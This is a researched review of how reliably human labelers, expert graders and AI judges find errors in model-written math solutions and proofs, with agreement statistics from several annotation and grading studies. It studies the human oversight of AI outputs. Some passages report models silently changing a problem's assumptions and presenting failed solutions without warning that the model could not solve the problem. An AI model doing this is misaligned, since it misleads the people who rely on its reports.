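No published experiment appears to have had readers of different mathematical skill judge the same model-written solutions, with some giving one verdict on the whole solution and others a verdict on each step. Such an experiment is needed to find out whether checking each step helps weaker readers more than stronger ones. Zhou and colleagues studied only undergraduates. Lim and colleagues asked participants about their experience with computers, AI and technical reading, but didn't measure mathematical skill or report results by background.

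The closest experiment concerns computer programs. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), experts and non-experts repaired programs written by models much weaker than today's. For some participants, another model divided the solution into smaller parts.

| Readers | Programs repaired without help | Programs repaired with the solution divided |
|---|---|---|
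| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Dividing the work raised both groups' performance by 33 percentage points, so the gap between them remained. Non-experts with this help did about as well as experts without it. The non-experts could already repair 30% of these difficult programs, so they had relevant skills to build on, which readers need according to the theory.

A person repairing a program has to produce something that works, so the repair rates don't measure how often readers would reject a sound proof because of an imagined error. The parts also came from a model trained to divide solutions in ways that help people, so simply cutting a proof at its existing steps might help much less.

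Wang and colleagues compared readers by need for cognition, a person's inclination to engage in effortful thinking, rather than by skill. On verbal puzzles, graphs reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 20 points among people who scored high on this measure, and made no reliable difference among those who scored low. But across both kinds of puzzle, graphs made people with higher scores more likely to reject correct answers. A more demanding display may make people who are inclined to think hard more skeptical in general, as well as better at finding particular errors.

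An experiment on mathematical skill would need to be considerably larger than most described here. Suppose researchers want to know whether stepwise judgment raises detection by 10 points more for non-specialists than for experts, and detection is around 70%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, they would need roughly 340 judgments of flawed solutions from each of the four combinations of skill and method, even if all the judgments were independent. With about 25 judgments in each, as in most of Lim and colleagues' formats, the standard error would be 18 points, nearly twice the 10-point effect.

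## What the labelling projects for process supervision show about trained labelers

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, but AI developers have paid people to judge model-written solutions step by step on a much larger scale. They use these judgments to test automatic checkers, or for process supervision, which means training a model on judgments of its steps instead of only its final answer. The developers wanted good labels and weren't trying to measure people, but their records show who could do the work, what help the labelers had and how often they agreed.

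*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the earliest of these projects. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger one at OpenAI, which produced the PRM800K dataset. For *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), annotators sorted errors by type. The collections by Zheng and colleagues and by Pandit and colleagues include olympiad problems.

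| Project | Problems | Labelers | Aids | What they marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* | Grade-school | 21 people who passed a four-question test | Reference solution | First major mistake |
| Liang and colleagues | Grade-school and competition | 30 science and engineering graduate students, 10 reviewers | Calculator, reference materials | Type of the earliest error |
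| Lightman and colleagues | Competition | People who passed a 30-question test | Final answer only | Each step up to the first bad one |
| Zheng and colleagues | Grade-school to olympiad | People with doctoral-level expertise who passed an examination | Reference solution and answer | First error |
| Pandit and colleagues | Olympiad | 52 people, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | Official solution, internet, mathematical software, language models | Every step |

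### Finding errors in grade-school solutions

The DeepMind researchers asked labelers to identify the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that says something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. To qualify, candidates had to label at least three of four test solutions correctly. The test used only solutions on which three researchers had unanimously agreed about the mistake, so the cases were fairly clear, but only 21 of 91 candidates passed.

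If all the candidates had been equally able, a pass rate of 23% would mean that each named the right step about 44% of the time. But their ability surely varied, and some may have misunderstood the instructions or not tried very hard. A test of four questions is also noisy, and someone who is right half the time would pass it 31% of the time.

The researchers therefore kept checking people after they had qualified. Two people labelled each solution to a fifth of the training problems, and the researchers removed anyone who agreed with the other labeler less than 75% of the time. They looked at the disagreements and found that the removed labelers had usually made the mistake. As a result, they lost 4 of the 21 labelers and 21% of the original training data.

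The remaining labelers agreed on the first error 92% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.915. Kappa is almost as high as the raw agreement because two people picking steps at random would seldom pick the same one. The researchers acknowledge that the measured agreement is slightly too high, because they calculated it on the same solutions they had used to decide which labelers to remove.

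### When the answer is right

The labelers did much worse on solutions whose final answers were right. Two people judged each of these solutions, and they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was fully sound. But they accepted most solutions, so much of this agreement would have happened by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34.

Suppose both raters flag the same share of solutions, q. By chance, they would disagree on 2q(1 − q) of them. Kappa equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the chance disagreement, so:

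0.34 = 1 − 0.13 / (2q(1 − q))

This gives q ≈ 0.11. In 1,000 solutions, the verdicts would look like this:

| | Second rater flags it | Second rater accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags it | 46 | 65 |
| First rater accepts it | 65 | 824 |

The first rater flags 111 solutions, and the second confirms only 46 of those flags, or 41%.

The published results allow a more direct check. The researchers evaluated ten versions of their system, using about 200 solutions from each that reached the right answer, and reported how many solutions both raters flagged and how many at least one flagged. Across the ten versions, both raters flagged an average of 2.4% of solutions, and at least one flagged 13.6%. A single rater therefore flagged about 8% on average, and the other confirmed only about 30% of those flags, which is even lower than the calculation from kappa suggests. For the version with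 the lowest error rate, at least one rater flagged 6.8% of solutions, but the two never flagged the same one. Its reported error rate of 3.4% is the average of 6.8% and zero.

These figures don't show whether the unconfirmed flags were false alarms by one rater or misses by the other. The researchers printed five randomly chosen solutions that had the right answer but a step marked wrong, and these suggest a mixture. One contained a real mistake. A boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet it travels, but the model wrote 0.2 liters, which is the amount for one foot. Another had a stray digit far to the right of the decimal point in a price calculation, which made no practical difference. A labeler had rejected a third because of a blank step before the final answer, but the researchers considered that solution correct.

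The researchers think agreement is low because a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly clear mistake, while a flaw that doesn't change the answer can be subtle. This seems right, and it means that people agree least when checking the answer wouldn't reveal the flaw.

### Agreement by type of error

Liang and colleagues found much higher agreement on a mixture of right and wrong answers. The answers came from 2024 models, which were much weaker than today's. Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and an expert then reviewed it. Each annotator first solved the question, then judged the answer and classified its earliest error. A logic error is a wrong method, a wrong equation or a missing case. A computing error is a slip in carrying out a correct plan, and an expression error is an incomplete or badly worded answer whose mathematics is otherwise right.

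| Judgment | Kappa, grade-school level | Kappa, competition level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Logic error | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Computing error | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Expression error | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Annotators agreed most about computing errors on the easier problems and least about them on the harder ones. Perhaps a computing slip is obvious in a short sum but hard to distinguish from a faulty method in a long algebraic argument. If so, some of the disagreement at competition level is about how to classify an error, not whether there is one. The figure for expression errors at grade-school level is based on only 15 answers.

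These results are quite different from DeepMind's. By the same arithmetic as before, if each annotator flagged about as many answers as the final labels mark wrong, a second annotator would confirm about 90% of the first one's flags at grade-school level and 85% at competition level. The main reason for the difference is probably that many flawed answers ended in a wrong result, which an annotator who had just solved the problem would notice.

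The researchers' data cleaning also helped raise the published kappas. They excluded work by any annotator whose accuracy against the final consensus was below 90%, as well as answers with several independent errors that they couldn't reliably order. The kappas cover exactly the items that remained.

The annotators also checked 4,000 problem statements, half of them faulty. Their agreement on these was lowest for contradictions between the stated conditions, with a kappa of 0.80 at grade-school level and 0.69 at competition level. Each condition can be reasonable by itself, so the reader has to compare them to find the contradiction.

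### A million labels without an accuracy rate

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions to competition problems. A model based on GPT-4, much weaker than today's, wrote all the solutions. Labelers gave each step one of three labels:

- Neutral: the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify.
- Positive: the step meets all of those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
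- Negative: anything else.

One of the problems asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Calling the numerator x and writing the denominator as 3x − 7 are positive steps. Repeating that the fraction equals 2/5 after using that fact would presumably be neutral. Going from 5x = 6x − 14 to x = 7 would be negative, because x is 14.

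Labelers give negative labels to false steps, but also to true statements that are unreasonable in context or depend on a calculation they can't easily verify. This rule is sensible for teaching a model to write solutions that people can follow, but it makes the labels harder to use as a record of errors found. A labeler who is quick at algebra might mark a large step positive, while a slower one following the same instructions might mark it negative.

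The screening test had 30 questions, for which researchers had marked the steps that a labeler could reasonably call wrong. Candidates had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. If each question counts once, someone who is right half the time has about a 0.3% chance of passing, compared with 31% for DeepMind's four-question test. But someone who is right 65% of the time still has about a 12% chance. The researchers also mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each of the ten later rounds of work. They removed people whose performance fell too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

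Lightman and colleagues collected over a million labels but don't report a detection rate, false-alarm rate or kappa for the labelers, although these checks must have produced a good deal of information about accuracy. They also don't say how many candidates failed, how well labelers scored on the later test problems, how often two labelers agreed about the same step, or what mathematical backgrounds the labelers had. Even the scores might reveal little about false alarms on sound solutions, because the test problems mainly showed whether people marked the steps that researchers considered wrong.

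The choice of solutions would also make such rates hard to interpret. The researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their best automatic checker had rated highly. In the main phase of the project, which produced about 95% of the data, only 13.2% of solutions reached the correct answer, so labelers could expect most solutions to contain an error. They also knew the correct answer, so if they accepted every step of a solution that reached a different one, they knew they had missed an error. Their task was mostly to locate an error that was almost certainly there, which is easier than deciding whether a chatbot's solution contains one.

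Labelers stopped checking a solution at the first step they marked negative, which saved time. But a labeler who wrongly marked an early step negative would never reach the real error, and the label would record the wrong location.

An automatic checker trained on the labels chose better among a model's solutions than one trained on final answers, and the solutions it chose had the right answer for 78.2% of test problems. So the labels contained useful information. But training on so many labels can average out a lot of random mistakes, so we can't infer from this result how accurate any one labeler was.

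### Doctoral-level labelers on harder problems

Zheng and colleagues hired experts with much more mathematical training, but these experts still often disagreed. Three of them looked for the first error in each solution. If their labels didn't match, a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth labelled the solution until three labels matched. The researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five labels matched.

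| Problem set | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: five experts needed | Sound: first three agreed | Sound: five experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school) | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

The gap in agreement between flawed and sound solutions partly reflects the scoring. Experts counted as agreeing on a sound solution if they all found no error, but on a flawed one only if they all named the same step. The 47.8% for Omni-MATH therefore excludes flawed solutions that all three experts rejected while naming different steps, so the share that all three rejected may have been considerably higher.

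However, the percentages exclude the solutions that the researchers discarded, about 30% of the total. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions in the final collection. Including the discarded solutions lowers this to about 46%. Zheng and colleagues warn that the discarded solutions may include some for especially hard problems, and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

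Some solutions seem to have been much harder to judge than others. Of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 25.6% needed exactly four experts and 26.6% needed five. If all the solutions had been equally hard, these figures would imply that each expert gave the eventual label less than half the time. The first three experts would then have agreed on only about a quarter of the solutions in the final collection, but they agreed on nearly half. Experts probably saw the error in some solutions immediately and stayed divided over others. Where they were divided, an extra vote or two may have settled the label without making it much more reliable.

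The final answers provide one check on the experts' consensus. Zheng and colleagues say that in under 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad problems, three experts agreed that a solution had no errors although its final answer was wrong. They discarded those solutions too. Such misses are rare, but the experts had the correct answer in front of them and could see that something must be wrong. There is no equivalent check for solutions with right answers.

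The shares mentioned earlier, of between 3.5% and 51.8% of right-answer solutions containing a flawed step, depending on the problem set, count only flaws that at least three people located in the same place. If experts found it harder to agree on flawed solutions than on sound ones, the researchers probably discarded more of the flawed ones, and the true shares would be higher. The grade-school figure of 3.5% is close to the 2.4% of solutions that both of DeepMind's raters flagged, and well below the 13.6% that at least one flagged. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the solutions, but requiring agreement lowers the number of reported errors.

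### Ninety minutes per solution

Pandit and colleagues' labels took by far the most work. Their annotators judged proofs and other solutions by three of the leading models of 2025. They spent an average of 90 minutes on each solution, or roughly ten minutes on each of its approximately nine steps. The contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment had 45 seconds for a whole solution.

The labelling took time because the instructions required detailed checks. When a solution used a theorem, annotators had to verify that all its conditions held and that the model had stated and applied its conclusion correctly. If the model wrote that a second case was similar to the first, they had to check that the same argument worked.

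The annotators in this effort caught errors that an automatic checker, a fairly strong open model, missed. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true in general. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. The second error is a global flaw, but the annotators could see the whole solution and had both the official one for comparison and explicit instructions to look for missing cases.

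After the initial labelling, each solution went through three rounds of review. The average review time of 63 minutes could be for one round or all three, but the total hours suggest it covers all three. At 90 minutes of labelling and 63 minutes of review per solution, 200 solutions would take 510 hours, which fits the "over 500 hours" that Pandit and colleagues report. If each round had taken 63 minutes, the total would have been about 930 hours. Each round therefore probably took around 20 minutes, which is enough to check someone else's labels but hardly enough to judge an olympiad proof from scratch.

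A reviewer who starts from existing labels may be inclined to accept them, so three reviews provide less protection against mistakes than three independent judgments. Pandit and colleagues don't report how often reviewers changed a label or how often annotators initially agreed. Annotators could also use language models as aids, so some of the errors they marked may have been found by a model. The final labels may well be very accurate, but we can't infer from them how many errors a mathematician working alone would have caught.

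### What the precautions contribute

Screening is probably the main reason trained labelers perform better than people in general. More than three-quarters of DeepMind's candidates couldn't reliably find clear mistakes in grade-school solutions, so the agreement among those who passed is little evidence of how an ordinary reader would do. Other projects didn't rely on qualifications alone. Zheng and colleagues tested people who already had doctoral-level expertise, and Liang and colleagues set a minimum accuracy for graduate students who had already met their entry requirements. A screening test partly measures willingness to read carefully and follow instructions, which a degree doesn't guarantee.

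Reference solutions seem to help most when labelers don't know how to solve the problem themselves. Zheng and colleagues say that before their annotators had references, hesitation slowed them and lowered the quality of their labels. But they don't report agreement before and after adding references, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A reference solution can also mislead labelers. The DeepMind researchers at first asked labelers to rewrite each faulty step, but some stayed too close to the reference even when the model had been following a different, valid approach. These labelers might also reject sound steps because they are unfamiliar. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid this kind of bias, and Pandit and colleagues told annotators that the official solution might not be the only valid one. Nobody has compared labelers with and without a reference on the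 same solutions, though the experiment would be simple.

Having several people label the same solution catches some individual mistakes and shows how much the labelers disagree. The measured error rate depends heavily on the rule for combining their verdicts. In DeepMind's data on solutions that reached the right answer, the error rate is more than five times as high when one of the two raters is enough to count an error as when both must flag it.

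Discarding disputed solutions makes a collection more reliable for testing automatic checkers, but less representative of what people have to judge. A student or mathematician can't skip the 30% of solutions on which experts would disagree. Removing unreliable labelers has a similar effect, since the published agreement rate then covers only the labelers who remained.

### Why these projects can't isolate stepwise checking

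All five projects asked labelers to find or classify particular errors, and none had a comparison group that only accepted or rejected whole solutions. We therefore can't say whether looking for particular errors helped the labelers catch more flaws. Much of their success could come from the screening, the reference solutions or the time they took.

The projects can't be compared with each other to measure skill, because the people with the most training usually got the hardest problems, and the projects used different aids and definitions of an error. DeepMind's labelers agreed on the first error 92% of the time, while Zheng and colleagues' first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The lower figure isn't evidence that the experts were less skilled, since their problems were much harder and three people had to agree instead of two.

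In most cases, the labelers' consensus also decides which solutions count as flawed. Researchers can measure a reader's detection rate only against verdicts that don't depend on that reader. They could take such verdicts from the existing collections to run the missing experiment on how skill affects people's judgment of individual steps.

Pandit and colleagues tested stepwise judgment with AI checkers. They asked 23 models to name the first error directly, and then to mark every step so that the first error could be read off the marks. They scored each model with the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. Marking every step improved the scores of 12 models and lowered those of 11. It helped eight of the ten models that had done best when naming the error directly, but only four of the other 13. We would expect the opposite if stepwise checking mainly helped weaker readers.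 They suggest that marking each step makes a model look more closely, which is useful only if it can judge the steps well. People may respond differently, since a weak reader who loses track of a long argument has a different problem from a weak model that accepts almost every step.

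## How reliably experts grade model-written proofs

As with the labelling projects, anyone who relies on an expert to grade a proof usually has nothing better to check the verdict against. Researchers can at least have a second expert grade the same proof, or have someone recheck disputed verdicts.

Four teams have had two or more experts grade the same model-written proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues did this for part of the Open Proof Corpus, their collection of proofs by six models from 2025, mostly for high-school olympiad problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) also used competition problems but graded proofs from 0 to 7, as the International Mathematical Olympiad does. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training to grade proofs in ten areas of university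 mathematics, and matched each to problems in the field they publish in. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) had three experienced graders of graduate mathematics assess graduate-level proofs in graph theory.

| Study | Proofs | Experts | Graded more than once | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 5,062 | 13 | About 10% | 90.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 435 in the main collection | 5 | More than 40% | Experts discussed gaps of more than 1 point |
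| Gonzalez and colleagues | About 1,360 | 48 | Wherever possible | A third expert settled disputes |
| Nader and colleagues | 110 | 3 | All | Kappa from 0.48 to 0.83 |

The main results of Gonzalez and colleagues use only the settled scores, which don't show how often the first two experts disagreed.

### What 90% agreement implies

In the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, pairs of judges graded roughly 500 proofs and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them. Judges accepted 43% of the whole corpus, and two people accepting proofs at random at that rate would agree 51% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 0.80.

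The team's estimate that each judge errs about 5% of the time treats all mistakes alike. But a coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from one judge overlooking an error. Suppose that every disagreement had this cause and that nobody ever rejected a sound proof. Let F be the share of proofs that are flawed and m the chance that a judge misses the flaw. Judges rejected 57% of proofs and disagreed on 9.6%, so:

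F(1 − m) = 0.57

2Fm(1 − m) = 0.096

Dividing the lower equation by the upper one gives 2m = 0.168, so m is about 8% and F about 62%. On these assumptions, a single judge catches 92% of flawed proofs, but about one in eight proofs the judge accepts is flawed. The true figure could be lower because unclear instructions caused some of the disagreements, or higher if judges often overlook the same errors.

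Judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, but they did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. Even if all of those verdicts were wrong, judges must have been confident in many of their other wrong verdicts.

### Why GPT-5's 89.3% is not a like-for-like comparison

Dekoninck and colleagues list the human figure of 90.4% at the top of a table of AI judges. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 89.3%, or 90.8% with a majority vote of five attempts. They conclude that AI models judge proofs at a human level.

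The human figure measures agreement between two people, while GPT-5's measures how often it matched the recorded human label, which may itself be wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score only 95%. We can estimate GPT-5's own error rate, e, if its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels:

0.893 = 0.95(1 − e) + 0.05e

This gives e ≈ 6%, close to the 5% estimate for people. So the difference in what the two figures measure may not matter much, at least if the mistakes are independent.

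A more serious problem is that the GPT-5 and human figures come from different proofs. GPT-5 judged 292 proofs from a general set of competition problems, of which 36% were sound. The human figure comes from the double-graded proofs across the whole corpus, which also includes sets chosen for other experiments. The researchers argue that this hardly affects the comparison. But GPT-5's score fell to 83.6% on 560 solutions to Putnam problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%. So the choice of proofs can change model scores considerably, and it might change human agreement too.

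The human judges also had more help than GPT-5. They saw an official solution where one existed and, after the first several hundred proofs, an AI-written list of possible errors. GPT-5 saw only the problem and the proof, although giving it the official solution made almost no difference (89.0%). Given sampling error alone, GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 5 points worse than people to 3 points better. A fair comparison would require a second person to judge the same 292 proofs.

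### Errors that experts overlook

Some of the mistakes that Dekoninck and colleagues' judges recorded are easy to miss. In one proof, the model DeepSeek-R1 showed that a certain sum is at least 3 − S/3, and that S is at least 3. It concluded that the sum is at least 2, which doesn't follow because 3 − S/3 is less than 2 whenever S is greater than 3. Each inequality is correct on its own, and a reader notices the mistake only by checking what happens when one is substituted into the other.

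In another, Grok 3 Mini checked a claim about triangles in the equilateral case and in a numerical example, then declared it true for all acute triangles. Dekoninck and colleagues note that *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier evaluation of olympiad proofs, also found models generalizing from simple cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited one 2004 olympiad geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, when it seemed to be stuck. A judge who doesn't look up the reference might assume that it supports the step.

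Models also made unstated changes to the problem. Gonzalez and colleagues describe proofs about arbitrary graphs that assumed the graph was finite so that an induction would end. Others ignored a requirement that the graph be connected.

Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues examined included a warning that the model couldn't solve the problem. OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of those.

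Long proofs were harder to grade. In Nader and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs averaged 3,976 words, compared with 243 for GPT-5's. Instructing the models to reason step by step raised the averages to 7,611 and 310. The experts said they had difficulty finding Gemini's core argument, so the instruction probably made its proofs harder to check.

Graders also had limited time. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent over 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Most proofs had two graders, so each would have spent around 25 minutes per proof, whereas Pandit and colleagues' annotators spent 90 minutes on each olympiad solution.

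Graders' expectations may also matter. For a medical dataset, Recchia and colleagues asked clinicians to evaluate a model's answers to exam questions, and partway through told them that the model got only about 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who evaluated every answer, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who divided the same questions among themselves, hardly changed. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the comparison can't isolate the warning's effect. Still, a mathematician who has learned to trust a strong model may read its proofs less suspiciously than a judge who expects half of them to fail.

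### How much a proof may leave out

Experts who notice the same gap can disagree about whether it matters, as mathematicians did over human-written proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues tried to prevent this with explicit rules. They told judges to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 out of 7 points in a competition, which allowed for an easily fixed slip or a missing special case that was easy to prove. Judges were to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, skipped long algebra, or cited a theorem that a quick web search wouldn't find.

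The researchers had told the models not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model couldn't prove a step it called trivial. Mathematicians in Weber's experiment, by contrast, often looked for ways to make sense of a strange claim in a colleague's work. The rule should make judges less likely to fill in a missing justification themselves, but they still have to decide what is "immediately obvious".

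Gonzalez and colleagues used six scores from 0 to 1, and counted 0.9 or more as a pass. A proof earned 0.9 if it left some small point unexplained, and 0.75 if it contained one isolated error. A missing explanation and an error can be hard to tell apart. For example, one problem concerns a graph in which every set of exactly half the vertices has many neighbors. A proof might apply this fact to a larger set without first choosing half the vertices from it. Adding that step fixes the proof, because the larger set has at least as many neighbors as the half chosen from it. The problem's rubric gives 0.9 if the author clearly intended this step, and 0.75 if the author seems to think the original assumption covers larger sets. Whether the proof passes therefore depends on what the grader thinks a language model meant, and two careful experts could disagree.

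The experts didn't always follow their rubric. It allowed proofs to skip steps that a specialist would find trivial, but Gonzalez and colleagues say that graders often deducted 0.5 or more when a model used an advanced theorem in place of the main derivation. Standards also seem to vary by subject. In complex analysis, the experts were more generous than some AI judges, apparently because they accepted unexplained steps in routine calculations, while those judges penalized them.

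### Where partial credit becomes a pass

Nader and colleagues had three experts grade proofs that five models wrote for 11 problems. Each model answered each problem twice, once when given just the question and once when also told to reason step by step. The experts had a reference solution and didn't know which model had written each proof. They scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, then separately converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect.

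| Pair of experts | Kappa, plain question | Kappa, step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| E1 and E3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| E2 and E3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The experts accepted about a quarter of the proofs. At that rate, two experts with a kappa of 0.83 disagreed on three or four of the 55 proofs in a column, and two with a kappa of 0.48 disagreed on about 11. Each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so the fall from 0.77 to 0.48 could well be due to chance.

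Nader and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different ideas of partial credit. This is plausible, since each expert decided alone whether a half-right proof counted as correct. In most cases, at least two experts identified the same type of failure, which suggests they often saw the same problem but gave it different weight. However, the kappas measure agreement only on final verdicts, so they don't show whether experts disagreed about credit or one of them missed an error.

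Ma and colleagues tried to make partial credit more consistent. Before the main grading began, two experts independently graded 108 solutions, discussed their differences and refined the grading method. Graders then had reference solutions and a marking scheme for each problem. Small differences still arose over proofs that deserved partial credit, and the graders settled them by discussion. A one-point difference has little effect on an average score, but it can decide whether a proof passes.

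### Disputes between people and AI judges

Two graders can pass the same share of proofs and still disagree about many of them. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts passed 67.7% of proofs, and the AI judge DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, passing 72.2%. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, so it disagreed with them on about 21% of all proofs. Many of these disagreements cancelled out in the overall pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro came closest to the experts' scores across the ten subjects, but still passed 38% of the proofs they had failed.

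Recchia and colleagues also found that experts outperformed the best models they tested on some error-finding tasks, but those models were from early 2025 or earlier and much weaker than today's. Both studies also relied partly on expert judgment to decide what counted as correct.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three inexpensive AI judges with a human grader on 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems. A proof passed only if all three judges gave it at least 6 out of 7. The judges' combined verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then graded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades.

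| Dispute | Regraded | GPT-5.5 sided with the human | GPT-5.5 sided with the AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges passed it, human failed it | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| AI judges failed it, human passed it | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| All | 40 | 22 | 18 |

The AI judges were the stricter side in most of the 121 disputes. Weighting the sample to match gives about 52% for the human and 48% for the AI judges, but the sample has too few proofs to distinguish this from an even split.

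In the disputes, GPT-5.5 usually accepted the outline of the argument and based its verdict on one technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Another grader's opinion can't settle that kind of question unless the competition has a rule about it, so these results don't mean that the human graders were wrong in nearly half the disputes.

Partial credit explains many of the other disputes. Human graders could give any score from 0 to 7, but the instructions limited the AI judges to 0, 1, 6 or 7. An AI judge that found a proof mostly right therefore had to choose between 1, a clear fail, and 6, a pass. Of the 45 proofs that the AI judges passed and the human grader failed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. Dekoninck and colleagues would have passed a proof with 5 points, which would remove some of these disputes.

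Even where GPT-5.5 and the human both judged that these proofs failed, GPT-5.5 scored them 0 or 1, and its scores differed from the human's by 2.9 points on average. Grayzel's check also covered only disputed proofs, so it can't reveal errors that the human and the AI judges both missed.

### When experts review the flags

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people check an AI judge's objections. Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, producing 1,395 proofs. The AI judge flagged 29 as wrong. Two members of the team with mathematical training read each flagged proof along with the judge's explanation. They overturned three flags and confirmed the other 26.

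All three overturned flags were in the number theory part of the *Elements* and concerned two propositions about square numbers. The AI judge rejected the model's proofs for leaving out cubes, which the proofs in the standard English translation cover but the propositions don't mention. The judge relied too heavily on a reference solution, as some of DeepMind's human labelers had done.

The 90% confirmation rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the judge or the experts. The judge was told to accept borderline proofs, so the errors it flagged should have been fairly clear. The experts saw its explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also checked few of the proofs the judge had accepted. They reviewed a random 18 of the 371 that took a different route from the standard proof and found no errors, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% of the 371 could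 still be wrong.

The AI judge missed eleven of the confirmed errors on its first check. It caught them only when the researchers had it run a separate check for geometric contradictions across the whole proof, such as inconsistent positions for the same point. Each step in these proofs could look sound alone, but the steps relied on incompatible pictures of the geometry.

### Whether rubrics and marked errors help

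None of these studies had experts grade the same proofs with and without a rubric, so the evidence that rubrics help is indirect. Dekoninck and colleagues clarified their grading instructions after a pilot in which four judges graded about 300 proofs, roughly 35% of them twice. Most of the disagreements they found came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions couldn't have prevented. This fits the idea that written rules settle many disputes about rigor but don't stop graders from missing errors, though it doesn't show how much the rules helped.

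Gonzalez and colleagues tested two rubrics on AI judges. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the experts' own rubric and at 0.67 under a stricter one that penalized the use of advanced theorems. They conclude that more detailed instructions have little effect. But the experts had graded by the more permissive rubric, so a judge that applied the stricter one faithfully should have agreed with them less. This suggests GPT-5.2 Pro largely failed to apply the extra restrictions. It doesn't show how well the model would have graded without any rubric.

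Giving experts a list of possible errors might help them miss fewer real ones. In Dekoninck and colleagues' project, OpenAI's o4-mini generated lists of up to four problems and their locations, without a verdict. Judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's before and after introducing the lists, and found no significant change in agreement. This is reassuring about bias, but it also gives no sign of a large benefit, because agreement would probably have increased if the lists had drawn attention to many real errors that judges would otherwise have missed.

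Experts asked to mark individual sentences can still mark different ones. Recchia and colleagues had two medical reviewers check 2,383 sentences in model-written arguments about surgery. At least one reviewer objected to 1,077 of them, but in 479 of those cases (44%) the other did not. Agreement was much higher on computer programs, where annotators had to support each verdict with test cases. The two annotators disagreed with each other or both contradicted the original label in only 32 of 650 cases.

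The comparison is loose, because running a program can settle whether it works. But graders of proofs can sometimes provide similar evidence, such as a counterexample to a false step or a case the argument omits. If they marked the step and gave this evidence, a second expert could check the objection without searching the whole proof again. This would help less with disputes about rigor or partial credit, where both experts may already agree on what is missing.

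## Checking AI proofs in mathematical research, on paper and by computer

Graders of competition proofs usually have an official solution to compare against. For a new research result there may be none, and only a few specialists may know the field well enough to judge the proof. One way around this is to test AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published.

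### Referees for research-level proofs

For *First Proof* (2026), a group of mathematicians chose ten questions that had come up in their own research. That February, they posted the answers online in encrypted form so that models couldn't look them up but the group could reveal them later. The questions covered only the last stage of research, when mathematicians already know exactly what they want to prove.

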